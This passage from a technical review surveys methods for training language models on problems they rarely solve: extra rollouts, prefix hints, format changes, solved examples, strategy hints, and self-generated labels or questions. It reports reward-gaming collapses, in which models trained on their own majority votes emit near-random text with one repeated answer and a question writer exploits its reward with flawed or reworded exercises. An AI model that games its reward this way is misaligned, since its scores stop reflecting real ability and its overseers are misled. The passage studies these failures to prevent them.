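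Whether a problem counts as hard also depends on the token limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 33.1 to 10.6 percent. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b attempted 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time, and almost a third moved between never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. A problem is therefore hard only for a particular model with a particular limit. Some apparent gains on hard problems, as in Yang's results, come from fitting an answer within the token limit.

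Selecting problems by a trained model's success causes the opposite error. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked at eight problems that the base model and the reinforcement-trained model both failed in all 16 rollouts, but a third setup solved at least once. That setup's accuracy on them fell from 9.4 percent in the original sample to 3.6 percent with 256 rollouts. Its first successes were partly luck, and the selection kept only the problems where it had been lucky. A sound test of new abilities should choose the problems with one set of rollouts and measure progress with another.

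### The same problems improve in different runs

If sampling noise alone determined which hard problems improved, different training runs would improve different ones. Duan (2026) tested this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* with 18 models trained from two 1.5-billion-parameter starting models. Duan sampled the starting models up to 256 times per problem and the trained models 64 times. The analysis covers problems that a starting model solved at least once but less than about 10 percent of the time.

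Runs by different groups, with different data and algorithms, tended to improve on the same problems. Duan estimates from this agreement that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain across runs. But gains for the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25, so the shared pattern depends mostly on the starting model and much less on the problem. This pattern explains only 28 percent of the variation in a single run's gains for one starting model and 36 percent for the other, and most of the rest is specific to the run.

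The agreement between runs fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities already present in a model, but Duan's results complicate the p(1 − p) rule. Among these rarely solved problems, the starting success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 with the gain for one starting model and 0.29 for the other. It accounted for roughly 4 and 10 percent of the variation that any signal could predict. The results of one other trained model predicted the gain better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. A single success makes learning possible, but the size of the gain depends on something the success rate doesn't measure. Duan's sample excludes problems with no success in up to 256 rollouts, so it can't show whether they follow the same pattern.

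### What online training adds on hard problems

The 2024 report attributed saturation mainly to offline methods, but any method that learns from right-or-wrong marks gets no signal from a problem when every rollout fails. An online run samples many rollouts for a hard problem, but a large enough stored batch would contain just as many. As with repeated rounds of RFT, fresh data makes a first success more likely only if training on other problems has improved the model on this one.

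Online training seems to have a substantial advantage on problems that a model solves occasionally. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO clearly improved performance on problems the starting model had rarely solved, while RFT on stored rollouts brought almost no gain. However, GRPO also learned from failures, which RFT did not.

Ordinary online training only partly overcomes saturation on problems the model never solves in dozens or hundreds of rollouts. The Olmo run left most of them unsolved, and reach was close to zero in Yang's 20 models. The exceptions are the artificial language, long training on unfamiliar puzzles, coding with detailed feedback, and Nguyen and colleagues' hard-only run. In these cases the model got much more practice on difficult problems than in an ordinary mixed run, or could build solutions from steps it had practised elsewhere. This supports the 2024 report's emphasis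 on hard problems, but it means that switching from stored to fresh rollouts is usually not enough to solve them.

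## Ways to learn from problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from right-or-wrong marks on a problem until at least one rollout succeeds, so any method for the hardest problems has to produce a first success. Researchers have tried sampling more rollouts, making the problem temporarily easier, showing the model solved examples and steering it towards different strategies. Some of their best-known results are scores on the same hard problems used in training, where a model can do well partly by remembering answers, so hard problems kept out of training give a better test.

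If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, training can return to the problem ten times, with eight rollouts each time, and still have a 92 percent chance that all 80 fail.

### More rollouts where success is rare

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling, which here takes 1/p = 1,000 rollouts per success on average. At 8,000 tokens per rollout, one correct solution requires an average of 8 million tokens.

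Sampling every problem this heavily would be wasteful. Suppose a training set has 900 problems that the model solves half the time and 100 that it solves 0.1 percent of the time. Giving every problem 1,000 rollouts takes a million in total, while giving the easier ones eight each and the hard ones 1,000 each takes 107,200. Never Give Up, which Noukhovitch proposes to counter the Matthew Effect, uses more rollouts on problems the model rarely solves.

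Such a method has to deal with stale data. Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some processors generating rollouts while others update the model. If a problem gets 16 rollouts per update, 1,000 rollouts take more than 60 updates, so the first failures come from a noticeably older model than the eventual success. A developer can discard the oldest failures or correct for their age with a probability ratio like the one in RAFT++, though this correction becomes unreliable once the older and current models differ a lot. Noukhovitch adds adjustments for stale data and applies Never Give Up to mathematics and code.

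GRPO also weights the single success heavily. In a group of 1,000 rollouts with one success, its formula gives that rollout an advantage of √999, or about 31.6, compared with 2.65 for one success in a group of eight. If the rollout reached the answer through faulty reasoning, training reinforces that reasoning unusually strongly.

Plain sampling also leaves many hard problems unsolved with any realistic number of rollouts. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct succeeded in 0.23 percent of rollouts on 1,000 hard problems from the DeepMath collection, or about one in 435. With 128 rollouts per problem, it solved 19 percent of the problems. If all the problems had been equally difficult, it would have solved about 25 percent. The successes are therefore concentrated on the easier problems, and many of the 81 percent it didn't solve must have success rates well below the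 average.

Raising the number of rollouts during training has had mixed results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 rollouts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems that it had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Final accuracy was about the same, and the smaller groups needed less computing time. But these problems had success rates of up to 12.5 percent. At that rate, five rollouts include a success about half the time, while at 0.1 percent even 64 rollouts include one only 6 percent of the time. Gains were also modest when NVIDIA used hundreds of rollouts per problem in BroRL.

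Extra rollouts use more compute, but they need no outside help except the answer key. The model also finds each solution under the conditions it will face after training, so it does not have to learn to work without a hint.

### Making the problem easier, then withdrawing the help

Suppose a hint raises p from 0.1 to 5 percent on the same problem.

| | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rollouts per success | 1,000 | 20 |
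| Rollouts for a 95 percent chance of a success | 2,995 | 59 |
| Groups of eight with at least one success | 0.8 percent | 34 percent |

With the hint, each success takes one-fiftieth as many rollouts, but the problem is easier. If training with the hint also raises the success rate without it to 1 percent, an unaided success takes about 100 rollouts, and training can continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the model learns only to follow the hint, an unaided success still takes 1,000 rollouts.

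In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues use the opening of a correct solution as the hint. The solution comes from a person or another trusted source, and the prompt includes a short prefix of it with an instruction to build on it. Training mixes these guided versions with the original problems. The model trains only on the text it writes itself, not on the prefix.

With its first eight steps supplied as a prefix, the ten-step solution from the support argument would appear once in 100 rollouts instead of once in 10 billion. The model still has to find those eight steps itself once the prefix is gone. Qu and colleagues argue that instruction-following helps by letting the model continue from steps it could not have written, and that backtracking helps by leading it to revisit those steps in its own words. After training, the model has a better idea of what to do from many points along the solution,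 and it needs to reach only one of them unaided.

The POPE experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it almost never solved in up to 128 rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens each. POPE solved 10 percent more of these problems than standard training did, measured by pass@16. On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a university-run competition for high-school students, its best scores were 58 percent for pass@1 and 83 percent for pass@16, compared with 48 and 77 percent for the starting model. Reinforcement learning without prefixes would probably have produced some of that improvement. The competition problems were new, but they weren't selected based on the model's failures, so the evidence that POPE helps with the hardest problems comes from the ones it trained on. The method also needs a trustworthy solution for every hard problem, which is much more than an answer key.

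Adding easier problems to the training set can limit how much a model improves on hard ones. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30 percent of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but stopped at a lower level than when the model trained on them alone. Mixing in problems with a 60 percent success rate gave even worse results. One reason is that, by the p(1 − p) rule, the learning signal from a problem with a 30 percent success rate is about 210 times as strong as the signal from one with a 0.1 percent rate. Adding prefixes raised pass@8 on the hard problems by about 13 percent relative to the mixtures. In a smaller experiment with one easy problem and one hard one, progress on the hard problem stalled when the easy one was unrelated. A closely related easy problem did less damage, but training was still slower than on the hard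 problem alone.

#### Changing the format of the question

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes problems easier without supplying any of the solution. It uses the known answer to rewrite each problem in three formats: multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten, and fill-in-the-blank with some digits of the answer showing. If the answer is 101, the last format might show only the first 1. The model must always write out the full answer rather than just name an option.

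Every problem starts in the four-option format. The model makes eight attempts, and if at least half are correct, the problem moves to the next format: ten options, then fill-in-the-blank, then the original wording. The update rule is ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems continued to rise with this schedule, but it soon stopped rising in a run that kept all the formats in equal proportions throughout.

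Multiple choice makes correct answers more common partly because guesses succeed more often. On problems the model had failed in all 64 rollouts, it got 33.8 percent right with four options, when random guessing would get 25 percent. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 12 percent, and about two thirds of its correct rollouts were guesses. This may explain the results of a preliminary experiment in which Chen and colleagues ran RFT on one format and then tested the model on the original wording. Accuracy reached 11.1 percent after training on four options, 15.5 percent after ten, and 18.9 percent after fill-in-the-blank.

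The paper compares the 18.9 percent with 1 to 4 percent for earlier methods, but those figures come from other papers with their own setups and aren't directly comparable. The 18.9 percent was also measured on problems whose answers the model had just trained on. When Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of RFT in their main experiment on 192 hard problems kept out of training, accuracy was only 2 to 4 percent. The table shows the results on those problems, where both starting models scored zero.

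| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RFT on fill-in-the-blank versions | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| GRPO on the original problems | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| NuRL with general clues | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| NuRL with partial solutions | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1 | 8.6 |

NuRL, the method from *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, has the model write its own hints from an explanation of the known answer. Cog-DRIFT did better than both versions of NuRL, but its lead over the better one on Qwen is fewer than five problems out of 192, and with that many problems the standard error of a score near 10 percent is about 2.2 points. Ordinary GRPO also reached 6.4 percent on Qwen, perhaps because of rare lucky successes or because Qwen models can improve even with uninformative rewards. The Llama result is much stronger evidence for Cog-DRIFT, which solved about 17 problems on an average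 run while ordinary GRPO gained nothing.

These are some of the best results on held-out problems with no success in 64 rollouts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, because a problem the model fails 64 times in a row probably has a success rate below 4.6 percent, and the average success rate afterwards was about twice that. Some of the gain may still come from shorter answers. Chen and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of what Qu and colleagues allowed, so a model could improve by finishing within the limit more often.

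Cog-DRIFT also preserved other abilities better than training with GRPO on the hard problems alone. Qwen's AIME 2024 score fell from 46.9 to 31.9 percent with GRPO but rose to 51.7 percent with Cog-DRIFT. At 128 rollouts per problem, the Cog-DRIFT model solved one more problem than the starting model on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, a gain of 3.3 percentage points on each test.

Finding suitable problems took a large share of the work. Chen and colleagues began with 37,500 difficult problems and sampled 64 rollouts for each, or 2.4 million in all. The model failed every attempt on 8,922 of them. They then used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to check these problems, and it flagged a third as incomplete or unanswerable. Some referred to missing figures. Others had an incorrect answer key, which in one case gave only one of a question's two solutions. The final training set kept the 958 problems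 on which GPT-5.4's usual answer matched the key. This filter probably also removed some sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4.

Flawed problems are an even bigger concern for methods that rely on more sampling. A problem with a missing figure will look extremely hard, so a rule that sends rollouts to the hardest problems will keep sending them to it. If the answer key is wrong, the first rollout marked correct will be one that reached the same wrong answer, and training will reinforce it. Checking the problems first could save far more compute than the check uses.

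### Supplying solved examples

Another way to get a first success is to show the model how to solve similar problems. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) did this during training. Each prompt initially had a 50 percent chance of opening with two solved examples, and that chance fell steadily to zero by the end. The model trained only on its own rollouts and was never trained to copy the examples.

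Agashe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five kinds of computer-generated puzzles. Each kind had a bank of 20 solved examples, with explanations written by GPT-5.2. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases, using a bank of 50 verified programs. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved. The prompt included examples only in the third column.

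| Task | Start | Start, examples in prompt | GRPO | GRPO with fading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule for rows of numbers | 4.7 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| Matrix operations | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Spelling words backwards | 4.3 | 4.0 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Sorting words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 75.7 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| Programming in Q | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 26.3 |

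Q is the closest of these tasks to one the model never solves. The fading examples raised the number of test problems solved from about 7 to 36 out of 136. With ordinary GRPO, the model had mainly learned to write valid code: 89 percent of its programs ran, but few were correct. The examples produced far more correct programs, although the share that were valid was lower, at 81 percent. Both runs received partial credit for passing some of the tests, so even ordinary GRPO could learn from programs that did not fully solve a problem.

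A higher initial success rate does not fully explain why the examples help. On the number-rule puzzles, they lowered the starting model's score from 4.7 to 2.0 percent, yet training with them gave a better final model. Starting training with examples in every prompt reduced the final score to 23 percent, below GRPO without examples, perhaps because the model came to depend on the examples.

The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. Agashe and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. This time, the examples raised the word sorting score from 20 to 67 percent but lowered the matrix operations score from 8.7 to 1.7 percent.

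The test problems were new, but they came from the same generators as the training problems. Two examples can show a model nearly everything it needs to sort words, but two olympiad problems may have no method in common. The results therefore support demonstrations most strongly for tasks with a shared procedure or unfamiliar syntax. In those cases, the method needs only 20 to 50 solved examples for a whole task, and the model needs none after training.

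#### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The more familiar way to use solved examples is to have the model imitate them before reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text and saving versions along the way. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning alone, imitation of written solutions alone, or imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

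On grade-school problems, reinforcement learning alone matched the two-stage method starting with the 10-billion-token version. On the harder MATH problems, the two-stage method stayed ahead throughout. A model with 4 billion parameters had the same gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to its original training narrowed it. The small models apparently lacked mathematical knowledge that reinforcement learning could not easily provide, and imitation was one way to supply it.

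The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k also depended on whether imitation came first. For one saved version of the model on the grade-school test, reinforcement learning alone improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After imitation, it improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which imitation had already raised substantially. Bansal and colleagues suggest that some of the sharpening in earlier studies comes from the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. When they supplied about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, imitation alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either method that used reinforcement learning.

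However, imitation lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Combining the two in every update preserved performance on these tests and gave the best pass@32 of any method with one solution per problem, though pass@1 was lower. Some reinforcement learning runs on the earliest versions of the model failed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. They also cite a warning that several earlier methods for mixing imitation and reinforcement learning looked good only because researchers had compared them with badly implemented imitation.

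Qu and colleagues had less success with imitation. Training on outside solutions often limited what later reinforcement learning could achieve, and inserting those solutions directly into reinforcement learning made it unstable. The starting models may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues used small models with little mathematical training, while Qu and colleagues used one that already reasoned well, so copying another style may have done it more harm.

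These experiments change how to read the 2024 contrast between imitation and exploration. RFT trains the model on solutions it has already produced, so it cannot provide a first success. Imitating someone else's solutions can, and exploration is then more productive because the model starts from a higher success rate. STILL-2 itself began with 1,100 solutions from stronger models. If imitation supplies missing knowledge and reinforcement learning then helps the model use it more reliably, imitation should produce a large early gain followed by a plateau. In POPE and the method with fading examples, the outside solutions guide exploration directly. All of these methods work better than unaided training in some settings, but part of the improvement comes from the outside solutions.

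### Trying different strategies

Encouraging variety in the model's own output needs no hints or solutions, but Qu and colleagues tried three common ways of doing so on their hard problems, and none clearly improved on standard reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning eventually produced some successes on about 6 percent of the problems. Adding a bonus for high entropy left this share about the same and made the model's outputs increasingly random. Raising the upper limit on the probability ratio, which had helped RAFT++, had a similar result. Training directly for pass@k did worse than training for pass@1, and the results got worse as k increased. If every rollout in a group fails, pass@k is also zero, so the objective cannot favour one failed attempt over another.

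Random variation in individual tokens is a poor way to find a new strategy. Suppose a solution requires an unusual opening idea, which the model tries 1 percent of the time, followed by 1,000 routine tokens, each of which it gets right 99.9 percent of the time. The model then produces the whole solution in 0.37 percent of rollouts. If an entropy bonus doubles the chance of the opening idea but lowers the accuracy of each routine token to 99.7 percent, the success rate falls to 0.10 percent, because the extra mistakes outweigh the more frequent opening idea. A hint that raised the chance of the opening idea to 50 percent without changing the accuracy of the routine tokens would give a success rate of 18 percent.

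*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) uses hints of this kind. GPT-4o mini writes two for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem" or "Generating functions", and nobody checks whether they lead to the answer. During training, each rollout gets one of the two hints at random or, half the time, no hint. The method, NudgeRL, then trains the model to give the same successful solutions without the hint.

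NudgeRL also changes the advantage so that it can favour success with a less promising strategy:

A = (reward − mean reward with the same hint) + λ × (mean reward with that hint − mean reward of the whole group).

Suppose a model generates four rollouts with each of two hints, and three succeed with the first hint but only one with the second. The mean reward across all eight is 0.5. With λ = 1, every success has an advantage of 0.5, as in GRPO before dividing by the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, a success has an advantage of 0.375 with the first hint and 0.625 with the second, so the model learns more from a success with the hint that usually failed. For any λ above 0 and up to 2, a correct rollout has a higher advantage than a wrong one. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is still zero.

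Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaged pass@1 over five mathematics tests. The starting model scored 40.2 percent.

| Method | Rollouts per problem | Average pass@1 | Tokens (millions) | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 8.1 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9 | 9.0 | 1.4 |

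NudgeRL matched 32-rollout GRPO using a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the compute. Compared with GRPO at the same number of rollouts, it needed 44 percent more compute, mainly for learning to work without the hints. But the runs were very short. NudgeRL used 9 million tokens, which is fewer than the number of complete rollouts in ProRL's 134-hour extension, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method would plateau higher.

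The NudgeRL results also don't show that strategy hints help with problems the model never solves. The five tests are general competition sets. On the hardest, the starting model scored 3.6 percent, NudgeRL reached 5.3 percent, and GRPO with 32 rollouts reached 5.8 percent. The efficiency gain may come mostly from problems the model could already solve in some way.

Randomly chosen hints gave better results than either the highest-ranked hints or hints the model wrote for itself, which supports the case for variety. On one AIME 2025 problem, NudgeRL learned to use a formula for the area of a polygon that GRPO had tried only once. Lee and colleagues note that their fixed set of hints may become less useful as the model changes during training, because the hint writer has no information about which strategies the model has already mastered.

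*Beyond Repeated Sampling* instead trains the hint writer, a 7-billion-parameter model that learns through reinforcement learning to suggest concepts to a fixed 32-billion-parameter model. This can adapt the hints to what the larger model fails to try on its own. But the larger model still needs hints on new problems, and its success rate without them does not change.

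## When the model supplies its own problems or answers

Hard problems with known answers are scarce, and STILL-2's training cycle used up its supply after a few iterations. Problems without answers are easier to find, and a language model can write new ones. Several groups have therefore let the model supply the answers, the problems or both. The risk is that the verifier then depends on the model being trained, which can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

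### Answers by majority vote

A model's most common answer to a problem is usually more accurate than a single attempt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this fact to design a training method called self-rewarded training (SRT). The current model generates 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems. For each problem, a program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout with that answer. An ordinary reinforcement learning update follows, and the process repeats on the next batch with the updated model.

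If a model reaches the right answer in 40 percent of rollouts and no single wrong answer in more than 10 percent, a vote among 32 rollouts will nearly always pick the right answer. The model then gets an accurate label for a problem it usually fails. But if the right answer appears in 10 percent of rollouts and a common mistake in 30 percent, the vote will usually pick the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single problem, training on labels chosen by vote pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

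Grading by vote is riskiest on the hardest problems. Eight wrong rollouts produce no learning signal when they are graded against an answer key. But if they are graded by vote and three share the most common answer, GRPO gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, so training reinforces a wrong answer.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training set was 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, SRT roughly matched training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems that shares its name with the algorithm, SRT kept pace at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the final performance of the run with true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving gradually.

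The training reward gave no warning of the collapse and jumped just as accuracy on the held-out tests fell. The model's drift from its starting point rose sharply at the same moment. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Such outputs earn full reward because all the rollouts give the same answer. The same collapse happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then put 0 in the answer box. In that paper, voting across reworded versions of each question made training more stable, but just adding the reworded questions to the training set did not.

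*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on very small datasets avoided the collapse.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the early success. Each update combines contributions from a batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct votes add up. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimate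 that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

They also changed the marks on a fixed set of rollouts from a smaller model. Flipping 20 percent of the marks at random left the average direction of the update intact. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct rollouts wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the match with the true direction fell to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 31 percent flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so the update would have pointed slightly the wrong way. Errors that follow a pattern are therefore much more harmful than random ones, and giving the same answer to every question is an extreme case of such a pattern.

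Majority votes were not a full substitute for true answers, even in short runs. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 updates, pass@1 on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 rollouts rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with votes and to 84.5 percent with true answers. Training on votes mostly made the model more likely to give its most common answer on the first try, while training on true answers did more to correct that answer when it was wrong.

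Fresh labels can also be a disadvantage. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem and stored the results. Training on these fixed labels was much more stable than SRT and reached similar accuracy, presumably because the labels could not drift towards an answer that was easy to repeat. But Wilson and colleagues found that early in training, fresh votes pushed the model in the right direction much more strongly than stored labels, even though the stored labels were nearly as accurate. The two studies used different models and lengths of training, so both findings could hold, with fresh votes helping at first and becoming dangerous later. A developer who stores labels can still score new rollouts against them.

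### An offline method that beat an online one

In each round of *RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025), the current model generates ten rollouts per problem, then trains for three passes to imitate those that match the majority answer. This is RFT with a majority vote in place of the answer key. The paper compares this with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), an online method that applies GRPO to majority votes. Both methods trained on 400 MATH problems for up to 15 rounds or passes. The table shows pass@1 on 100 other MATH problems.

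| Model | Start | TTRL | RoiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.9 | 29.8 | 58.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.0 | 22.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.5 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

RoiRL was far ahead of TTRL on two of the three models, and a round took 1.8 hours, compared with 4.7 for a pass of TTRL. RoiRL regenerates its data every round, so it is semi-online and doesn't test training on one stored batch. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear against the claim that offline methods saturate early.

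The online baseline was also weak. Arzhantsev and colleagues ran TTRL on its default settings, although they describe it as very sensitive to them. The limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout probably cut off many solutions from Phi, a model built for long reasoning, so some of RoiRL's gain may come from learning to finish sooner. Finally, they stopped a run when its accuracy on the training problems stopped improving, and they reported the best round. Measuring that accuracy requires the true answers, and the table would not show a later collapse.

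Their mathematics suggests why the method should stall. If a model fitted each round's data perfectly, the probability of each rollout after the round would be

new probability proportional to weight × old probability,

with a weight of 1 for rollouts that match the majority and 0 for the rest. After one such round, every rollout on a training problem would give the majority answer, and no later vote could change it. Real training fits the data imperfectly, and learning from one problem affects others, so later rounds still have something to do. But on Qwen, entropy fell almost to zero under RoiRL and stayed fairly high under TTRL. RoiRL is good evidence that cheap rounds of imitation can produce large early gains. It does little to show that they can avoid a plateau.

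### Problems written by the model

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with no problems at all. It makes two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver, and trains them in turn with GRPO:

1. The questioner writes questions, and the solver, held fixed, answers each one several times.
2. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to indicate a suitable level of difficulty. It loses reward for questions worded like others in the batch.
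3. The updated questioner, now held fixed, writes a new pool of questions. The system keeps those on which between 30 and 80 percent of the solver's answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions, with its own majority answers as labels.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and compared its average score on seven mathematics tests with that of R-Quest, their modified version.

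| Method | Start | Best of rounds 1 to 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

R-Zero peaked in round three and ended well below the untrained model. To find out why, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent in round five. The invalid questions had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

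The reward for disagreement helps explain this. When a question lacks a condition, the solver has to guess it, and different guesses lead to different answers, so a flawed question can look suitably difficult. The filter made the problem worse, since only 27.6 percent of the questions it kept in round five were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass.

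To test whether this harmed the solver, Li and colleagues trained it on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The solver's final score was 46.5 with the invalid questions, almost the same as before training, and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

The questioner also repeated itself. In round five, three types of question made up 59.5 percent of a sample of 200. R-Zero penalizes repetition according to the size of each group of similarly worded questions, but its grouping split the most common type into 22 groups. If that type made up 30 percent of a batch, the penalty would be 0.30 for a single group but would average only about 0.014 across 22 equal groups. The questioner could keep writing the same exercise with almost no penalty by changing the wording, notation or numbers.

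The answers also became less accurate. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a fall in R-Zero's label accuracy from 79 to 63 percent. By round ten of the rerun, the solver's majority answer was right on only 2 percent of the valid questions.

R-Quest adds a check for each weakness. Before the first round, the solver learns to label flawed questions invalid from examples marked by GPT-5.6-Sol. During training, the questioner loses reward if at least five of nine solver responses label its question invalid. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the questioner gets no reward for a question if any of the eight is essentially the same exercise. If a fraction p of the batch is of the same type as a question, that question passes with probability (1 − p)^8, which is 43 percent when p is 10 percent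 and 6 percent when p is 30 percent.

Both checks raised R-Zero's peak score. Over ten rounds, performance still collapsed late in training without the validity check, but declined less without the novelty check. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 made the questions more varied but lowered mathematics scores, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar exercises. On OctoThinker-3B, a Llama-family model, R-Quest's best score in five rounds was 30.7, compared with 28.3 for R-Zero.

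R-Quest avoided the collapse but still plateaued. It scored above 49.1 in every round, so more than half of its total gain over the base model came in round one. The last five rounds raised its best score by only 0.3 points. The system also used outside help, because its solver learned to spot invalid questions from a stronger model's judgements.

The validity check also made many errors. In round ten, the solver rejected 86 percent of invalid questions on a held-out test but, judging by the reported scores, also rejected about 40 percent of valid ones. Its majority answers were correct for 55 percent of the valid questions in the round-ten sample. R-Quest remained stable despite these errors, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered mistakes do limited harm.

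### The model as its own marker

A model can also judge answers directly instead of voting on them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using true labels on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from what they all say. A program can generate any number of puzzles with exact solutions, and adding people makes them harder.

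One model, Gemma 3 4B in the main experiments, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one repeatedly. Solutions it usually judged correct became the chosen answers in DPO pairs, and those it usually judged incorrect became the rejected answers. Training used puzzles with two or three people unless otherwise stated. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people.

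| Training | Model's own judgements | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| One round with revision | 42.2 | – |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | – |
| Puzzles with 2 to 5 people, mixed | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| 2 to 3 people, then 4 to 5 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

In the revision method, the model criticised a wrong solution and tried again, and each pair contrasted the failed attempt with a revision the model judged correct. The three rounds of self-judged training gained 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, and the last gain is within the noise. Qi and colleagues tried several thresholds for accepting a judgement and reported the best results, so the table slightly overstates how well the model's own judgements work.

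The slowdown came more from the model's own judgements than from the offline method. After the first self-judged round, a second one raised accuracy from 40.7 to 43.3 percent. When the second round started from the same model but used true labels, accuracy rose to 53.2 percent, so the model still had plenty to learn from two- and three-person puzzles, even with stored pairs and DPO.

Those judgements were poor. On a test of 100 solutions, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. If pairs came from solutions like these, the correct solution would be ranked above the wrong one in about 60 percent of the pairs that contained one of each. This signal is weak, but DPO can still learn something from it.

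The larger Gemma 3 12B did nearly as well with its own judgements as with true labels. It rose from 47.5 percent to 52.8 with self-judged training and revision, compared with 53.6 after one round with true labels. But the true-label run did not include revision, so correct labels may be able to achieve more than that. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 19.4 percent with its own judgements, compared with 30.6 with true labels. Self-judged training also left pass@32 largely unchanged, which suggests that it mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

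### Harder search also finds the verifier's errors

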